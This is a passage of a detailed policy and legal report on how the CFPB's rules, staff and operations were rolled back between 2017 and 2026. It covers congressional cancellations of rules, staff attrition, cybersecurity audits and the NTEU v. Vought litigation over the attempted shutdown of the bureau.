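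Presidents seldom agree to cancel rules written by their own appointees, so Congress mostly uses the act after the White House changes parties. The act also gives a new Congress another chance to cancel rules that agencies issued in the last months of the previous one.

In July 2017 Cordray issued a rule that stopped financial companies from using arbitration clauses to keep customers out of class actions. Republicans could not yet replace him, but they cancelled his rule with a congressional resolution. Vice President Mike Pence broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate, and Trump signed the resolution on 1 November. Some Republicans wanted to cancel the payday rule the same way, but neither chamber voted on a resolution before the May 2018 deadline, so it was left to the bureau to undo that rule.

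Congress used the act again in 2025 against a rule on overdraft fees that Chopra had issued the previous December. Under the rule, large banks could have charged $5, charged only enough to cover their costs, or treated overdrafts like other loans. The Senate voted 52–48 and the House 217–211 to cancel the rule, and Trump signed the resolution on 9 May.

### Agreeing with the challenger

Companies often sue to overturn new rules, and a new director can side with them instead of defending the rules. In 2024 the bureau limited most late fees charged by large credit card companies to $8. Banking groups sued in Texas, and a judge suspended the rule. In April 2025 the bureau told the judge that it now agreed the rule was illegal. Both sides asked him to cancel it, and he did so the next day.

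The bureau also joined the trade groups suing to overturn a January 2025 rule that would have removed medical debts from credit reports. In July 2025 another Texas judge cancelled the rule, concluding that it went beyond what the Fair Credit Reporting Act allows.

These joint requests removed rules without public comment, and the judge heard no defense from the bureau that wrote them. A director who believes a rule is illegal does have good reason not to defend it. But when the payday repeal was challenged earlier, the bureau under Uejio asked the court to dismiss the case even though he disagreed with the repeal.

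Other groups can sometimes defend a rule in court. In May 2025 a judge let the Financial Technology Association defend the bureau's open banking rule, which requires banks to share customers' data with other companies when the customers ask. Two weeks later the bureau joined the challengers in asking the court to reject the rule, according to Orrick's *CFPB Rulemaking Tracker*. The bureau then decided to rewrite the rule. It asked for comments in August 2025 and sent a proposal to the White House for review a year later, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 “Open Banking” Proposal To OIRA For Review*.

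If a court has cancelled a rule, a later director has to write a new one from scratch. This is especially hard after a ruling like the one on medical debt, because companies can use the judge's reading of the statute against the replacement. Late fees may return to the agenda sooner. In July 2026 the bureau was preparing to ask the public for information about them, according to Law360's *CFPB Eyes Credit-Card Late Fees For Possible Rulemaking*.

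### Withdrawing guidance

Guidance explains how the bureau interprets the law but, unlike a rule, does not bind companies. The bureau can usually issue or withdraw it without public comment. On 12 May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents, some from as far back as 2011 and others from Trump's first term, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. The documents included 13 advisory opinions, eight policy statements and seven interpretive rules. The withdrawal took effect the same day.

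The bureau had begun reviewing its guidance only the month before. It withdrew the documents while the review continued and said the decision was "not necessarily final", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*. Companies lost the bureau's explanations of the law, but the laws did not change. A later director could reissue the documents just as quickly.

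### The lending rules of 2026

The bureau also used the slow procedure, and finished faster than it had with the payday rule. It proposed new rules on lending discrimination in November 2025, issued them on 22 April 2026 and put them into effect on 21 July, eight months after proposing them.

The old rules recognised the "effects test", or disparate impact, which needs no proof of intent. The new rules state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for it. The act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and the bureau reads those words as covering only intentional discrimination. It argues that earlier regulators relied on records of congressional debate instead of the act's text. It also warns that the test may push lenders to balance their lending by race, which could violate the Constitution, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Final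 Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

The new rules also narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. They stop for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special programmes for disadvantaged borrowers. In June the bureau withdrew its Kraninger-era guidance on setting up such programmes, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026).

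Two consumer groups and two companies that help lenders detect discrimination sued in Washington in May. According to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, they argue that "on the basis of" covers effects, and cite *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 Supreme Court decision that applied disparate impact to employment. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so lenders are already following the new rules, and both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed a second suit on 29 October.

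The bureau claims that the law does not allow the effects test at all. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* suggests that the administration may want the question to reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority could well agree. If it did, no later director could restore the test without a new law. By contrast, the bureau repealed the payday underwriting rules mainly because it weighed the evidence differently, and a later director could weigh it differently again.

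The bureau also finished narrowing its rule on small-business lending data in 2026. Dodd-Frank requires lenders to report on applications for credit from small businesses, including those owned by women and minorities. The 2023 rule covered businesses with revenue of up to $5 million a year. The new one lowers that limit to $1 million, covers fewer lenders and types of credit, and requires less information. The bureau said it made the change because many of the 2023 requirements went beyond what the statute needs, the National Law Review reported. Because Congress had ordered the data collection, the bureau could shrink it but not abolish it. Before the change, Rise Economy and several small businesses had sued over the bureau's delay in enforcing the 2023 rule, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rise Economy v. Vought*.

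### Comparing the routes

Congress can cancel a rule quickly, and the cancellation is close to permanent, whereas a later director can restore guidance or resume enforcement in a day.

| Route | Speed | Legal risk | What a later head can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce that the bureau will not enforce a rule | Immediate | Low, because courts rarely review enforcement choices | Start enforcing it again at once |
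| Withdraw guidance | Immediate | Low, because guidance normally needs no public comment | Reissue it at once |
| Join a challenger in court | One day to about ten weeks after the joint request in the 2025 cases | Moderate, because a judge must agree and others may defend the rule | Write a new rule, unless the court's reading of the law prevents it |
| Cancel a rule through Congress | Four to five months after the bureau issued it | Very low, because the act bars most court review | Issue only a substantially different rule, unless Congress passes a new law |
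| Repeal or amend a rule through public comment | 8 months from proposal for lending discrimination, 20 for payday loans | Highest, because a court can review the reasons | Repeat the whole procedure |

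## Losing staff without mass layoffs

A later director can restart examinations or reissue guidance quickly, but only if the bureau still employs people who know how to do the work. Civil service rules let a federal agency fire most career employees only for poor performance or misconduct, after notice and with a right of appeal. Abolishing their jobs requires a formal reduction in force, which court orders have blocked at the bureau almost continuously since February 2025. But leaders can still reduce the staff by giving employees reasons to leave.

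### Mulvaney and the career staff

Mulvaney froze hiring on his first day in November 2017, at first for 30 days and then for the rest of his time at the bureau. He never attempted mass layoffs. A hiring freeze shrinks an agency only as fast as people leave, the losses fall on whichever teams they leave, and a successor can lift the freeze at once.

Mulvaney gained more control by adding political appointees. When he arrived, nearly all the bureau's employees were career civil servants, including its division heads. He left the division heads in place and put appointees beside them, with titles such as "policy associate director". One appointee, Eric Blankenstein, oversaw supervision, enforcement and fair lending. The career managers kept their jobs, so they had no dismissal to appeal, but they now shared their authority with someone who answered to Mulvaney. In 2018, it emerged that Blankenstein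 had claimed in 2004 blog posts that hoaxes outnumbered real hate crimes. The career head of the fair lending office told colleagues she was concerned, but Blankenstein stayed until the following year.

The leaders who arrived in 2025 controlled career managers by making them ask for permission. After the stop-work orders that February, divisions needed written approval from Paoletta for urgent work. According to the Federal Reserve OIG, he told staff on 2 March that work required by law needed no approval, but he did not say which work that was. The research division compared its tasks with the statutes, concluded that the law required nearly all of them, and told him it planned to resume sharing its research. He agreed the same day. The enforcement division had fewer specific duties to cite, and asked for approval to work on its lawsuits, its open investigations and its whistleblower line.

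### The advisory boards and the student loan office

Dodd-Frank requires the director to establish a Consumer Advisory Board, which must meet at least twice a year. In early June 2018, members of the board publicly criticised Mulvaney for cancelling its meetings. Two days later he dismissed all 25 members, along with the members of two other councils that advised the bureau on community banks and credit unions. The bureau said that smaller boards would save money and that the dismissed members could not apply to join them. Mulvaney appointed the new boards that September. Because the law gave board members no fixed terms, he could replace his critics and still have the board that Congress required.

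He treated student lending in a similar way. In May 2018 he announced that the Office for Students and Young Consumers would become part of the bureau's financial education office. The bureau called this a change to its organisation chart. Consumer groups feared the staff would write advice for borrowers instead of helping to build cases against loan companies.

Seth Frotman, who led the student loan work, resigned in a letter to Mulvaney dated 27 August 2018. He was also the bureau's student loan ombudsman, a post Dodd-Frank created to help borrowers with complaints about private loans. He wrote that the bureau had "abandoned the very consumers it is tasked by Congress with protecting". He accused its leaders of weakening enforcement, deferring to the Education Department and suppressing a report on the fees that banks charged students for accounts promoted on campus.

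His letter gave one side of a dispute, but the report existed. The bureau released it that December after a freedom of information request, and it showed that Wells Fargo charged students higher average fees than other providers. The ombudsman's post stayed empty for about a year, although the law requires someone to hold it. The eventual replacement came from a company that serviced student loans.

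### How 679 people left

The bureau's staff fell 39 percent, from 1,748 employees in January 2025 to 1,069 in July 2026. GAO attributes the loss of 679 employees to retirements and voluntary separations.

Many federal agencies lost staff in this period, so the bureau's leaders did not cause every departure. The federal workforce shrank by 12 percent up to September 2025, and the SEC's by 18 percent, according to PYMNTS's *SEC Staffing Levels Dip 18% Under Trump* (2026). MeriTalk's *GAO Warns OPM Workforce Cuts Could Worsen Longstanding Skills Gaps* reported that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce, shrank by 35 percent in the 15 months to March 2026, partly through layoffs. The CFPB lost a larger share than any of these without completing a layoff, although its figure covers a slightly longer period.

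The pressure on staff began with forced leave. Between 9 February and 5 April 2025, employees recorded about 343,000 hours of paid administrative leave, according to the Federal Reserve OIG, equal to a year's work for about 165 people. In the peak two-week period, the hours were equivalent to 1,447 employees on full-time leave. Some may have taken leave for other reasons, but most were following an instruction to record leave unless their managers told them to work.

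During those weeks, only 67 employees also accepted a government-wide offer to resign and stay on the payroll for several months. The OIG separately counted 575 people who left voluntarily or whose fixed terms expired between 20 January 2025 and the end of January 2026. Most of the loss therefore came in the first year. Some of these departures were not fully voluntary, since employees whose terms expired had not chosen to leave, and others resigned while their employer was trying to abolish their jobs.

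The bureau also made its jobs less attractive by reducing employee benefits. The reduction was in arbitration when GAO reported on 1 December 2026. An employee who thinks it breaks Dodd-Frank's rule on matching what the Fed offers has to wait for a ruling, and may leave for another job before then.

In February 2025 the bureau agreed to end the leases on its regional offices in Atlanta, Chicago, New York and San Francisco. A year later it agreed to give up its Washington headquarters after learning that another bank regulator, which owned the building, had transferred the property to the government's property agency. In March 2026 the bureau was still discussing a smaller space in the same building, but by May it had chosen a different office in southwest Washington.

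### The order to move to Washington

In May 2026 the bureau told its remaining staff, about 1,100 people, to work from the new headquarters. The roughly 650 who lived within 50 miles had to report by 13 July and the other 450 by 31 August, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB’s Return-to-Office Plan Sets Stage for Resignation Wave*. The office had room for about 550 people.

Vought then gave employees outside the Washington area until 14 July to accept or refuse. "Declining a management-directed geographic reassignment will result in your separation from the CFPB," he wrote in a notice quoted by Banking Dive. The bureau would count silence as a refusal. Federal agencies can generally move a job to another city and remove an employee who refuses to relocate, so the bureau could use the order to lose staff without a reduction in force. If all 450 had refused, about 650 people would have remained,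 not many more than the 556 in the layoff plan that the courts were blocking.

Past relocations suggest many would have refused. When the Agriculture Department moved two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City in 2019, most of the affected employees left. In June, Cai reported in *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog* that Reuters also expected resignations at the CFPB.

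Few employees had left by July, when the bureau still had 1,069, about 30 fewer than in May. Some may have been waiting for the deadline or hoping for a reprieve. GAO reports that the bureau has put the move on hold until a Senate-confirmed director can review it. Employees in Chicago or San Francisco can keep their jobs for now, but not knowing for how long probably encourages some of them to look elsewhere.

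### Which staff left first

Lawyers and others in the enforcement division left fastest. The table compares the OIG's April 2025 count with the figures in the bureau's March 2026 layoff plan, as summarised by Orrick (2026). The April count excludes the 67 people who had accepted the resignation offer.

| Division | April 2025 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 243 | 137 | −44 percent |
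| Supervision | 453 | 350 | −23 percent |
| All other divisions | 927 | 687 | −26 percent |
| Whole bureau | 1,623 | 1,174 | −28 percent |

Transfers between divisions could explain part of the difference, but the fall in casework is a more likely cause. Lawyers who join an agency to bring cases have little reason to stay once it drops those cases, and law firms and state attorneys general want their skills. Examiners also had little to do, but their training is more specific to bank regulators, so they may have fewer places to go.

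The bureau's leaders could not choose who left. Their layoff plan would have cut supervision more deeply than enforcement, but departures cut enforcement more deeply. An agency that shrinks through departures is also likely to lose the people with the best job options elsewhere, who may be the ones it most needs, whatever its priorities.

### The cybersecurity audits

Cybersecurity provides the clearest evidence of how departures affected work that the new leaders still wanted done. The bureau holds customers' complaints, some containing social security numbers, and confidential records about banks. The inspector general rates the bureau's security programme every year from 1 to 5, where 4 counts as effective. The rating fell from 4 in fiscal 2024 to 2 in fiscal 2025, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *2025 Audit of the CFPB's Information Security Program* (2025). At level 2, an agency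 has written security policies but does not apply them consistently.

Cancelled contracts probably caused more of that first fall than resignations did. About 65 people worked on the programme at the start of 2025, and two-thirds of them were contractors. By the end of February the bureau had ended or cut the contracts for monitoring and testing its systems, and contractors made up a quarter of the remaining team. Those proportions imply that the team had lost more than half its members in two months.

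The next audit came out on 28 October 2026 (Hill, 2026, *CFPB Audit Flags Cybersecurity Gaps Amid Staff Departures*). The rating was still 2, and this time the inspector general found that lower staffing had "hindered the agency's ability to perform key activities". FedScoop's *Understaffed CFPB’s security program has foundational ‘weaknesses,’ OIG says* gives examples. The bureau had left one person to manage its data inventory, which made it harder to track what it needed to protect. Staff losses also delayed a review of known vulnerabilities. The bureau suspended some of its risk management work in March 2025 and had reassigned it by June 2026.

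More than 18 months after agreeing to end the leases on its closed regional offices, the bureau had not checked whether the computer equipment it left there was secure. It cited the litigation and a lack of approval for travel as the reasons. The inspector general warned that outsiders might have gained access to sensitive data. The bureau replied that those offices had no databases containing such data and that it had begun removing the equipment, according to FedScoop's *CFPB can’t say if it secured IT assets at regional offices*.

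Christopher Chilbert, the bureau's chief information officer, objected that the October audit "lacks important context". He pointed out that the bureau had suffered no major security incident in fiscal 2026, reduced vulnerabilities by 55 percent and shut down 46 systems. Retiring old systems makes an agency easier to protect, but a year without a major incident may partly reflect luck.

The rating is weaker evidence of the effect of departures than the specific findings, such as the single person in charge of the data inventory. The same inspector general lowered the Fed's rating to 2 in 2026 and gave a stricter scoring method as one possible reason, according to FedScoop's *Fed watchdog pushes central bank toward more streamlined IT operations*. But the Fed's rating fell by only one level in fiscal 2025, when the CFPB's fell by two.

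### The case for a smaller bureau

The bureau's leaders argue that it had far more staff than its legal duties require. Geoffrey Gradler, then the deputy director, made this case in a memo to Vought on 27 March 2026. He relied on the director's power under Dodd-Frank to "fix the number of" employees, and argued that a smaller workforce could meet the bureau's obligations and use public money more efficiently (Gradler, 2026, *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan*). Vought approved the plan and said he intended to fulfil those obligations "in the most efficient manner" (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026, *CFPB workforce restructuring plan*).

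Complaint handling partly supports this argument. The bureau received about 897,000 complaints in June 2026, two-thirds more than in January 2025, with far fewer employees. Its system sends most of them to companies automatically. The Federal Reserve OIG found that about 17,100 were waiting for an employee in June, 3,800 of them for more than 30 days. The bureau's researchers were also still publishing. Automation can replace some labour, and an agency's size under one director doesn't prove that it needs to be that size.

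Examinations and investigations are harder to automate, but the law sets no minimum for either, so a director can claim to meet the duty with almost any number of staff. In April 2025 Paoletta and two other lawyers concluded that 207 employees would be enough, but a year later the leaders' estimate was 556. Government Executive's *Consumer watchdog agency asks court for permission to slash its workforce by two-thirds* (2026) reported that a union official called even the higher number "laughable", although the union has an obvious interest in keeping jobs.

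Gradler also made a financial argument for the layoffs. The bureau had paid its employees $526.4 million in fiscal 2025, more than the new funding cap allowed for all its spending in fiscal 2026. According to Banking Dive, he wrote that complying with the law without layoffs would be "mathematically impossible". But the 2025 figure covered a larger workforce. In July 2026 the chief financial officer told the court that the bureau could afford its current staff indefinitely, as long as spending did not grow faster than labour costs. He gave "natural attrition" as one reason, so the departures had helped remove the financial case for the layoffs.

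### Replacing lost experience

A director who wants to rebuild the bureau can announce new priorities in a day, but the federal government takes about 100 days on average to fill a job. New examiners then need training. At the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, a recruit usually takes three to four years to become a commissioned examiner, who is qualified to lead examinations. CFPB staff told the Federal Reserve OIG that the bureau's own commissioning programme was inactive from the stop-work orders of February 2025 until at least January 2026. Trainees who stayed therefore lost about a year of progress and had few examinations in which to practise.

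Recruits also learn from experienced colleagues, who may no longer be there. At OPM, 57 percent of those who left had at least 11 years of federal service, according to MeriTalk. The CFPB's retirements suggest that it lost some of its longest-serving staff too. *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, 2026) reported that experts on those agencies, which have also lost many employees, do not expect them to replace that knowledge quickly. The Agriculture Department's two research agencies had largely regained their numbers about two years after the move to Kansas City, but their workforce was much less experienced.

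Some people do come back. Frotman returned under Chopra and became the bureau's general counsel. But he had spent the years in between campaigning on student debt, and a lawyer who has moved to a bank or a law firm may be harder to attract. The lower funding cap would also limit how many people the bureau could recruit.

New employees would also be the easiest to remove. Federal recruits usually serve a probationary period of a year or two, during which they have little protection against dismissal. In February 2025 the bureau dismissed all 182 of its probationary and fixed-term employees within three days. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found no performance problems in any of their records, and most got their jobs back only because two courts intervened.

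## The attempted shutdown and the court case against it

The same week in February 2025 that the bureau dismissed its newest employees, it prepared to lay off nearly everyone else and came within hours of sending the notices. The staff union had already sued. The question in its case, *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought*, is whether a president who may shrink an agency may also close it without Congress's approval. No court had given a final answer by early December 2026.

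### The week of 10 February

The fullest account of that week is the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which Judge Amy Berman Jackson issued on 28 March. She based it on the bureau's emails and two days of testimony. The government disputed her interpretation of the events, but not what people had said and done.

Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, entered the bureau's headquarters on 6 February. By the next day they had access to all its unclassified systems, and an error message had replaced its homepage. Musk posted "CFPB RIP" with a tombstone emoji. Vought became acting director that evening. The bureau's chief information officer later wrote that, as he understood it, Vought himself had decided to delete the homepage.

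Vought's first order, on 8 February, halted examinations, investigations and new rules, except for work "required by law". His second order, at 8:30 am on Monday 10 February, had no such exception. "Please do not perform any work tasks," he wrote. Anyone with an urgent matter needed written approval through Paoletta. That day Trump told a reporter that he wanted the bureau "totally eliminated".

Paoletta made one exception that same evening, letting the bureau's researchers continue to calculate the average prime offer rate, a figure that mortgage lenders depend on. He did not let the complaints office resume its required work until 27 February. By then about 16,000 complaints were waiting, and the team that helps people facing imminent foreclosure had been idle for 17 days.

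On 11 February Paoletta ordered the bureau to cancel nearly all the contracts of six divisions, including 102 in enforcement and 20 in complaint handling. The bureau cancelled all five contracts that the complaints office had identified as necessary to meet its legal duties.

Meanwhile, the bureau was planning a reduction in force with help from OPM, the government's personnel agency. It agreed to pay OPM an initial $171,925 for advice, and asked permission to give employees only 30 days' notice, less than the rules normally require. It gave two reasons for the request, Vought's stop-work order and an executive order on reducing the federal workforce. The bureau planned to lay off about 1,175 people first by abolishing whole offices and divisions, and then the remaining staff 60 to 90 days later.

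The bureau planned to send the first notices on Friday 14 February. Shortly after midnight, the union's lawyers filed their arguments for an emergency order, and Jackson called a hearing for 2 p.m. When the layoff team learned of the hearing, it pressed OPM for the last documents and said it could not wait until the end of the day. At 2:27 p.m., with the hearing under way, a member of the team sent the list of employees to dismiss. But the team did not send the notices in time. By about 5 p.m. the two sides had agreed to an order that stopped layoffs, the deletion of data and the return of the bureau's reserves until Jackson could rule.

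### What the judge found

Planning continued after the agreement. On 20 February Adam Martinez, the bureau's chief operating officer, told colleagues the agency would be "wiped out within 30 days", according to an employee who testified under a pseudonym. A week later the bureau told staff it had packed up their belongings for them to collect. Another employee said a senior executive had predicted that the CFPB would become a room with "five men and a phone in it". Martinez did not vouch for that account, and said that keeping so few posts would have contradicted Vought's and Paoletta's instructions.

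The government told the court that this was an ordinary pause under new leadership. It pointed out that Trump had nominated a permanent director, which would make little sense if he planned to close the agency. Martinez supported this account in a written statement that left out Vought's instruction to do no work.

His testimony on 10 March was very different. He agreed that it was not typical to order employees to do nothing, to cancel contracts before reviewing them or to dismiss every probationary employee at once. He also agreed that the bureau had been winding down in the week of 10 February, and that it would already have ceased to exist if the court had not intervened.

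The government also relied on Paoletta's email of 2 March, which told staff that they should have been doing legally required work all along. He sent it on a Sunday afternoon, the day before the first hearing on the injunction. Jackson did not believe him, because the bureau had used the stop-work order to justify dismissals and layoffs, and nobody had withdrawn it. She asked why the government would object to an order that only protected the work the law requires. Its lawyer replied that the phrase was too vague, although the bureau's leaders had used it in their own emails.

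On 28 March Jackson found that the new leaders had tried to close the bureau completely, that their plan had not changed, and that they had "absolutely no intention of operating the CFPB at all".

The evidence for the February attempt is very strong, because the official who was organising the layoffs confirmed it. Jackson's finding about what the leaders intended in late March depended more on inference. By then the leaders had restored some contracts and let some offices resume work, and Martinez said he no longer knew their aim. Jackson put more weight on the fact that the layoff team was still meeting and nobody had told it the plan had changed. Less than three weeks after her ruling, the bureau tried again to lay off most of its staff, which fits her interpretation.

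Her opinion mistakenly describes OPM as an agency run by Vought, who ran the White House budget office. He therefore did not control both sides of the request for shorter notice, although she suggested that he did. But the bureau did make the request, which listed the 1,175 jobs.

Two weeks earlier, a judge in Maryland had ruled on a suit by the city of Baltimore to stop the bureau from giving away its reserves. Judge Matthew Maddox refused an injunction on 14 March because he saw no proof that the bureau was trying to abolish itself and no final decision to defund it, according to ABA Banking Journal. He was ruling only on the bureau's money, and he had written statements but not the testimony that Jackson heard.

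### The claim that only Congress can close an agency

The union's main argument was about the separation of powers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought*. Congress created the bureau by law and gave it duties, so only Congress can abolish it. Jackson relied on the 1952 decision in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills and held that a president's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress. The government denied that Trump was closing the CFPB and did not claim that either source gave him the power to do so.

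The union also argued that the stop-work order violated the Administrative Procedure Act, because it halted work that the law required and Vought had no reasoned basis for it. The union further claimed that Vought was not lawfully in charge, because the Vacancies Act does not cover dismissals. Jackson did not need to decide that question.

Much of the government's defence concerned whether Jackson could hear the case at all. Federal employees generally have to take disputes about their jobs to specialised bodies created by civil service law, and the government argued that this ruled out the union's claims. Jackson put the issue aside. She saw the case as being about the closure of an agency, and several of the plaintiffs did not work at the agency.

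The government then argued that the union was challenging the management of a whole agency, while the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts review only specific, final decisions. The Supreme Court has insisted on that limit, partly to keep judges from running agencies day by day. Jackson answered that the stop-work order was a specific decision with immediate consequences, since the bureau had cited it when it dismissed people and put others on leave. She thought the decision to close the bureau was specific enough too, because "the agency is either open or it's not."

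The government answered the constitutional claim by citing *Dalton v. Specter*, a 1994 Supreme Court case about the closure of a naval shipyard in Philadelphia. The Court held that an official who goes beyond a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. By this reasoning, the union was presenting a complaint about the Dodd-Frank Act as a constitutional one. Jackson replied that Congress had given the president the final decision on shipyards, whereas no law lets him decide whether to have a CFPB.

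The government's last argument was that the public had elected Trump and had an interest in letting him set the bureau's priorities. Jackson agreed that this would weigh heavily if the union wanted her to decide how vigorously to enforce a particular law, or how to divide the bureau's attention between banks and nonbanks. But the Constitution also requires a president to "take care that the laws be faithfully executed", and a president who dislikes a law can ask Congress to change it. Her ruling did not cover Vought's order of 8 February, which had halted examinations and investigations.

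She found support in *Seila Law*, in which the Supreme Court had assumed that the bureau would continue to exist. The Court struck down the director's protection from dismissal but kept the rest of the statute in force, partly because no other agency had the staff to take over the bureau's work or the authority to enforce all the laws the bureau enforced.

### Plaintiffs and legal duties

A federal court can hear a lawsuit only from someone with standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. The challenge to the repeal of the payday lending rule had ended in 2022 for lack of standing. The union avoided that problem by suing with people and organisations that depended on specific services the bureau had stopped providing.

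One plaintiff was Eva Steege, an 83-year-old Lutheran pastor in hospice care who wanted to settle her student loans before she died. In January 2025 the bureau's staff told her she qualified to have the debt forgiven and was owed a $15,000 refund. They planned to meet her again on 10 February, but the bureau cancelled the meeting after the stop-work order. It also dismissed the student loan ombudsman that week. Steege died on 15 March, and her husband took her place in the lawsuit.

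The National Consumer Law Center, which publishes legal guides and trains lawyers, had lost its largest publications contract when the bureau cancelled its subscription. It also used the bureau's reports and complaint data in its work. The Virginia Poverty Law Center referred callers to the bureau's complaints system. Some members of an association of the bureau's employees risked losing health insurance while seriously ill.

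Several of these injuries occurred because the bureau failed to do something Congress had specifically ordered, such as keeping a student loan ombudsman. That gave the plaintiffs identifiable losses and Jackson something definite to protect. A borrower who would have benefited from a cancelled examination of her lender would have had a much weaker case, because she would probably not have known about the cancellation and no provision of Dodd-Frank entitled her to the examination.

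### What the injunction covered

Jackson's *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) required the bureau to reinstate the probationary and fixed-term employees it had dismissed, and allowed it to fire people only for their own performance or conduct. It banned all reductions in force. It also barred Vought from enforcing the stop-work order or achieving the same result another way, such as through forced leave. The bureau had to give employees either office space or the equipment to work from home.

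The bureau also had to preserve its data and withdraw the contract cancellations. It could halt work under an individual contract after deciding it did not need that contract for its legal duties, but it could not finalise the termination. Jackson wanted to be able to restore everything if the union won. A contracting officer had estimated that replacing the contracts would take six months to a year or more.

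Complaint handling was the only service to the public that the order described in detail. It required the bureau to keep its telephone number, website and database running, and to monitor and answer complaints, including urgent ones.

The injunction did not require the bureau to examine any lender, bring any case or write any rule, because Jackson wanted to leave the bureau's leaders the discretion the law gives them. The new leaders could therefore obey the injunction and still drop most of the bureau's lawsuits that spring. Hundreds of employees also resigned, which the ban on layoffs did not prevent.

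The order also left out the bureau's money. The temporary agreement of 14 February had stopped the bureau from returning its reserves, but the union no longer asked for that protection, and Jackson wanted to know why, Banking Dive reported. She did not rule until December on whether Vought had to request new funding.

### The April layoffs

The government appealed the next day and asked for the order to be suspended, according to Orrick's *U.S. District Court Blocks CFPB Shutdown; Trump Administration Seeks Immediate Stay* (2025). The case went to Judges Gregory Katsas, Neomi Rao and Cornelia Pillard of the federal appeals court in Washington.

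On 11 April the appeals judges suspended part of the injunction while they considered the appeal. The bureau could lay off employees if its leaders decided, after a "particularized assessment", that it did not need them to carry out its legal duties. The test resembled the one Jackson had set for halting contracts, but it let the officials who wanted to shrink the bureau decide how many employees those duties required.

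Six days later the bureau sent layoff notices to 1,483 employees. The layoffs would have left about 200 people. The bureau's leaders defended the cuts as the result of the assessment by Paoletta and two other lawyers. Even if the lawyers had begun work before the appeals court ruled, they had little time to consider the duties of each person or team.

Jackson suspended the layoffs the next day to examine whether the bureau had followed the appeals court's order. On 28 April the three appeals judges restored the complete ban until they decided the appeal. They wanted to make sure the plaintiffs could still get a meaningful remedy if they won.

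### The appeals court changes course

On 15 August the panel ruled for the government, two to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, accepted two arguments that Jackson had avoided or rejected: that claims about lost jobs belonged in the civil service system, and that the remaining plaintiffs had not identified a final decision that a court could review. The majority said the union had combined many separate actions, such as dismissals and cancelled contracts, and called them a decision to close the bureau. Relying on *Dalton*, it also concluded that the plaintiffs' real complaint was about a statute, so they could not avoid the limits on statutory claims by bringing a constitutional one.

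Pillard dissented. She thought the evidence supported Jackson's finding of a single decision to shut the bureau, and that Congress had not left that decision to the bureau's leaders. If courts could not intervene, a president could abolish agencies that Congress had created.

The majority was reasonably concerned about judges supervising an entire agency because they distrust its leaders. But the remedies it left open would not protect the bureau. In separate cases, a dismissed examiner might win back a job and a contractor might win compensation, but neither could obtain an order to keep the agency running. By the time those cases ended, the examiner might have no office, systems or colleagues to return to.

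The panel delayed the effect of its decision so that the union could ask for a rehearing, which kept the injunction in force. On 17 December the appeals court agreed to hear the case again en banc, meaning before all its active judges. It also vacated the panel's decision, so that decision no longer counts as precedent. The full court heard argument on 24 February 2026 and had not ruled when the bureau produced a new layoff plan five weeks later.

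### The plan to keep 556 employees

The bureau adopted the new plan on 31 March 2026. The plan would keep 556 posts. Unlike the April 2025 plan, it would leave what the bureau's leaders considered enough staff in every main area of work, including supervision, enforcement, complaints and research.

News reports and lawyers have described the size of the cut differently, depending on where they start counting. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the bureau had about 1,723 employees before the cuts began and about 1,174 when it submitted the plan to the court. A reduction to 556 is a cut of 53 percent, or about half, from 1,174 and 68 percent from 1,723, which is the "two-thirds" in American Banker's *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*. The 68 percent figure includes about 550 people who had already left, so it better describes how much capacity the bureau would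 have lost since 2025, while the 53 percent figure better describes the risk to the remaining employees.

| Plan | Employees to lay off | Employees left | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | About 1,175, then the rest | Few or none | Agreed court order on 14 February, before any notices went out |
| April 2025 | 1,483 | About 200 | Jackson suspended the layoffs a day after the notices |
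| March 2026 | About 618 | 556 | On hold until a new director reviews it or the court ends the pause |

Vought asked the full appeals court either to allow the new layoffs at once or to send the question back to Jackson with a 45-day deadline. He argued that circumstances had changed since she issued the injunction. He cited the new plan, changes in the bureau's funding, and *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that limited how far an injunction can protect people who are not part of a lawsuit. The union agreed that Jackson should consider these points first, but opposed the deadline.

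On 19 June the appeals court refused to allow the layoffs. It asked Jackson to decide only whether the new circumstances justified changing or ending the injunction, and set no deadline. It kept the rest of the case and put it on hold. The court left the injunction in place but still has not decided whether Jackson was right to issue it, so American Banker was wrong to report that the court had upheld it.

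She did not rule on the plan either. Trump had nominated Brian Johnson as director nine days before the appeals court's order, and both sides now agreed that he should have the chance to decide whether he wanted the layoffs. NTEU and CFPB's *Joint Status Report and Motion for Partial Stay of Proceedings* (2026), filed on 9 July, proposed a pause until 60 days after his confirmation, or until 3 January 2027 if the Senate had not confirmed him by then. The government, which had wanted a decision within 45 days, was now willing to wait months. The bureau promised to keep obeying the injunction.

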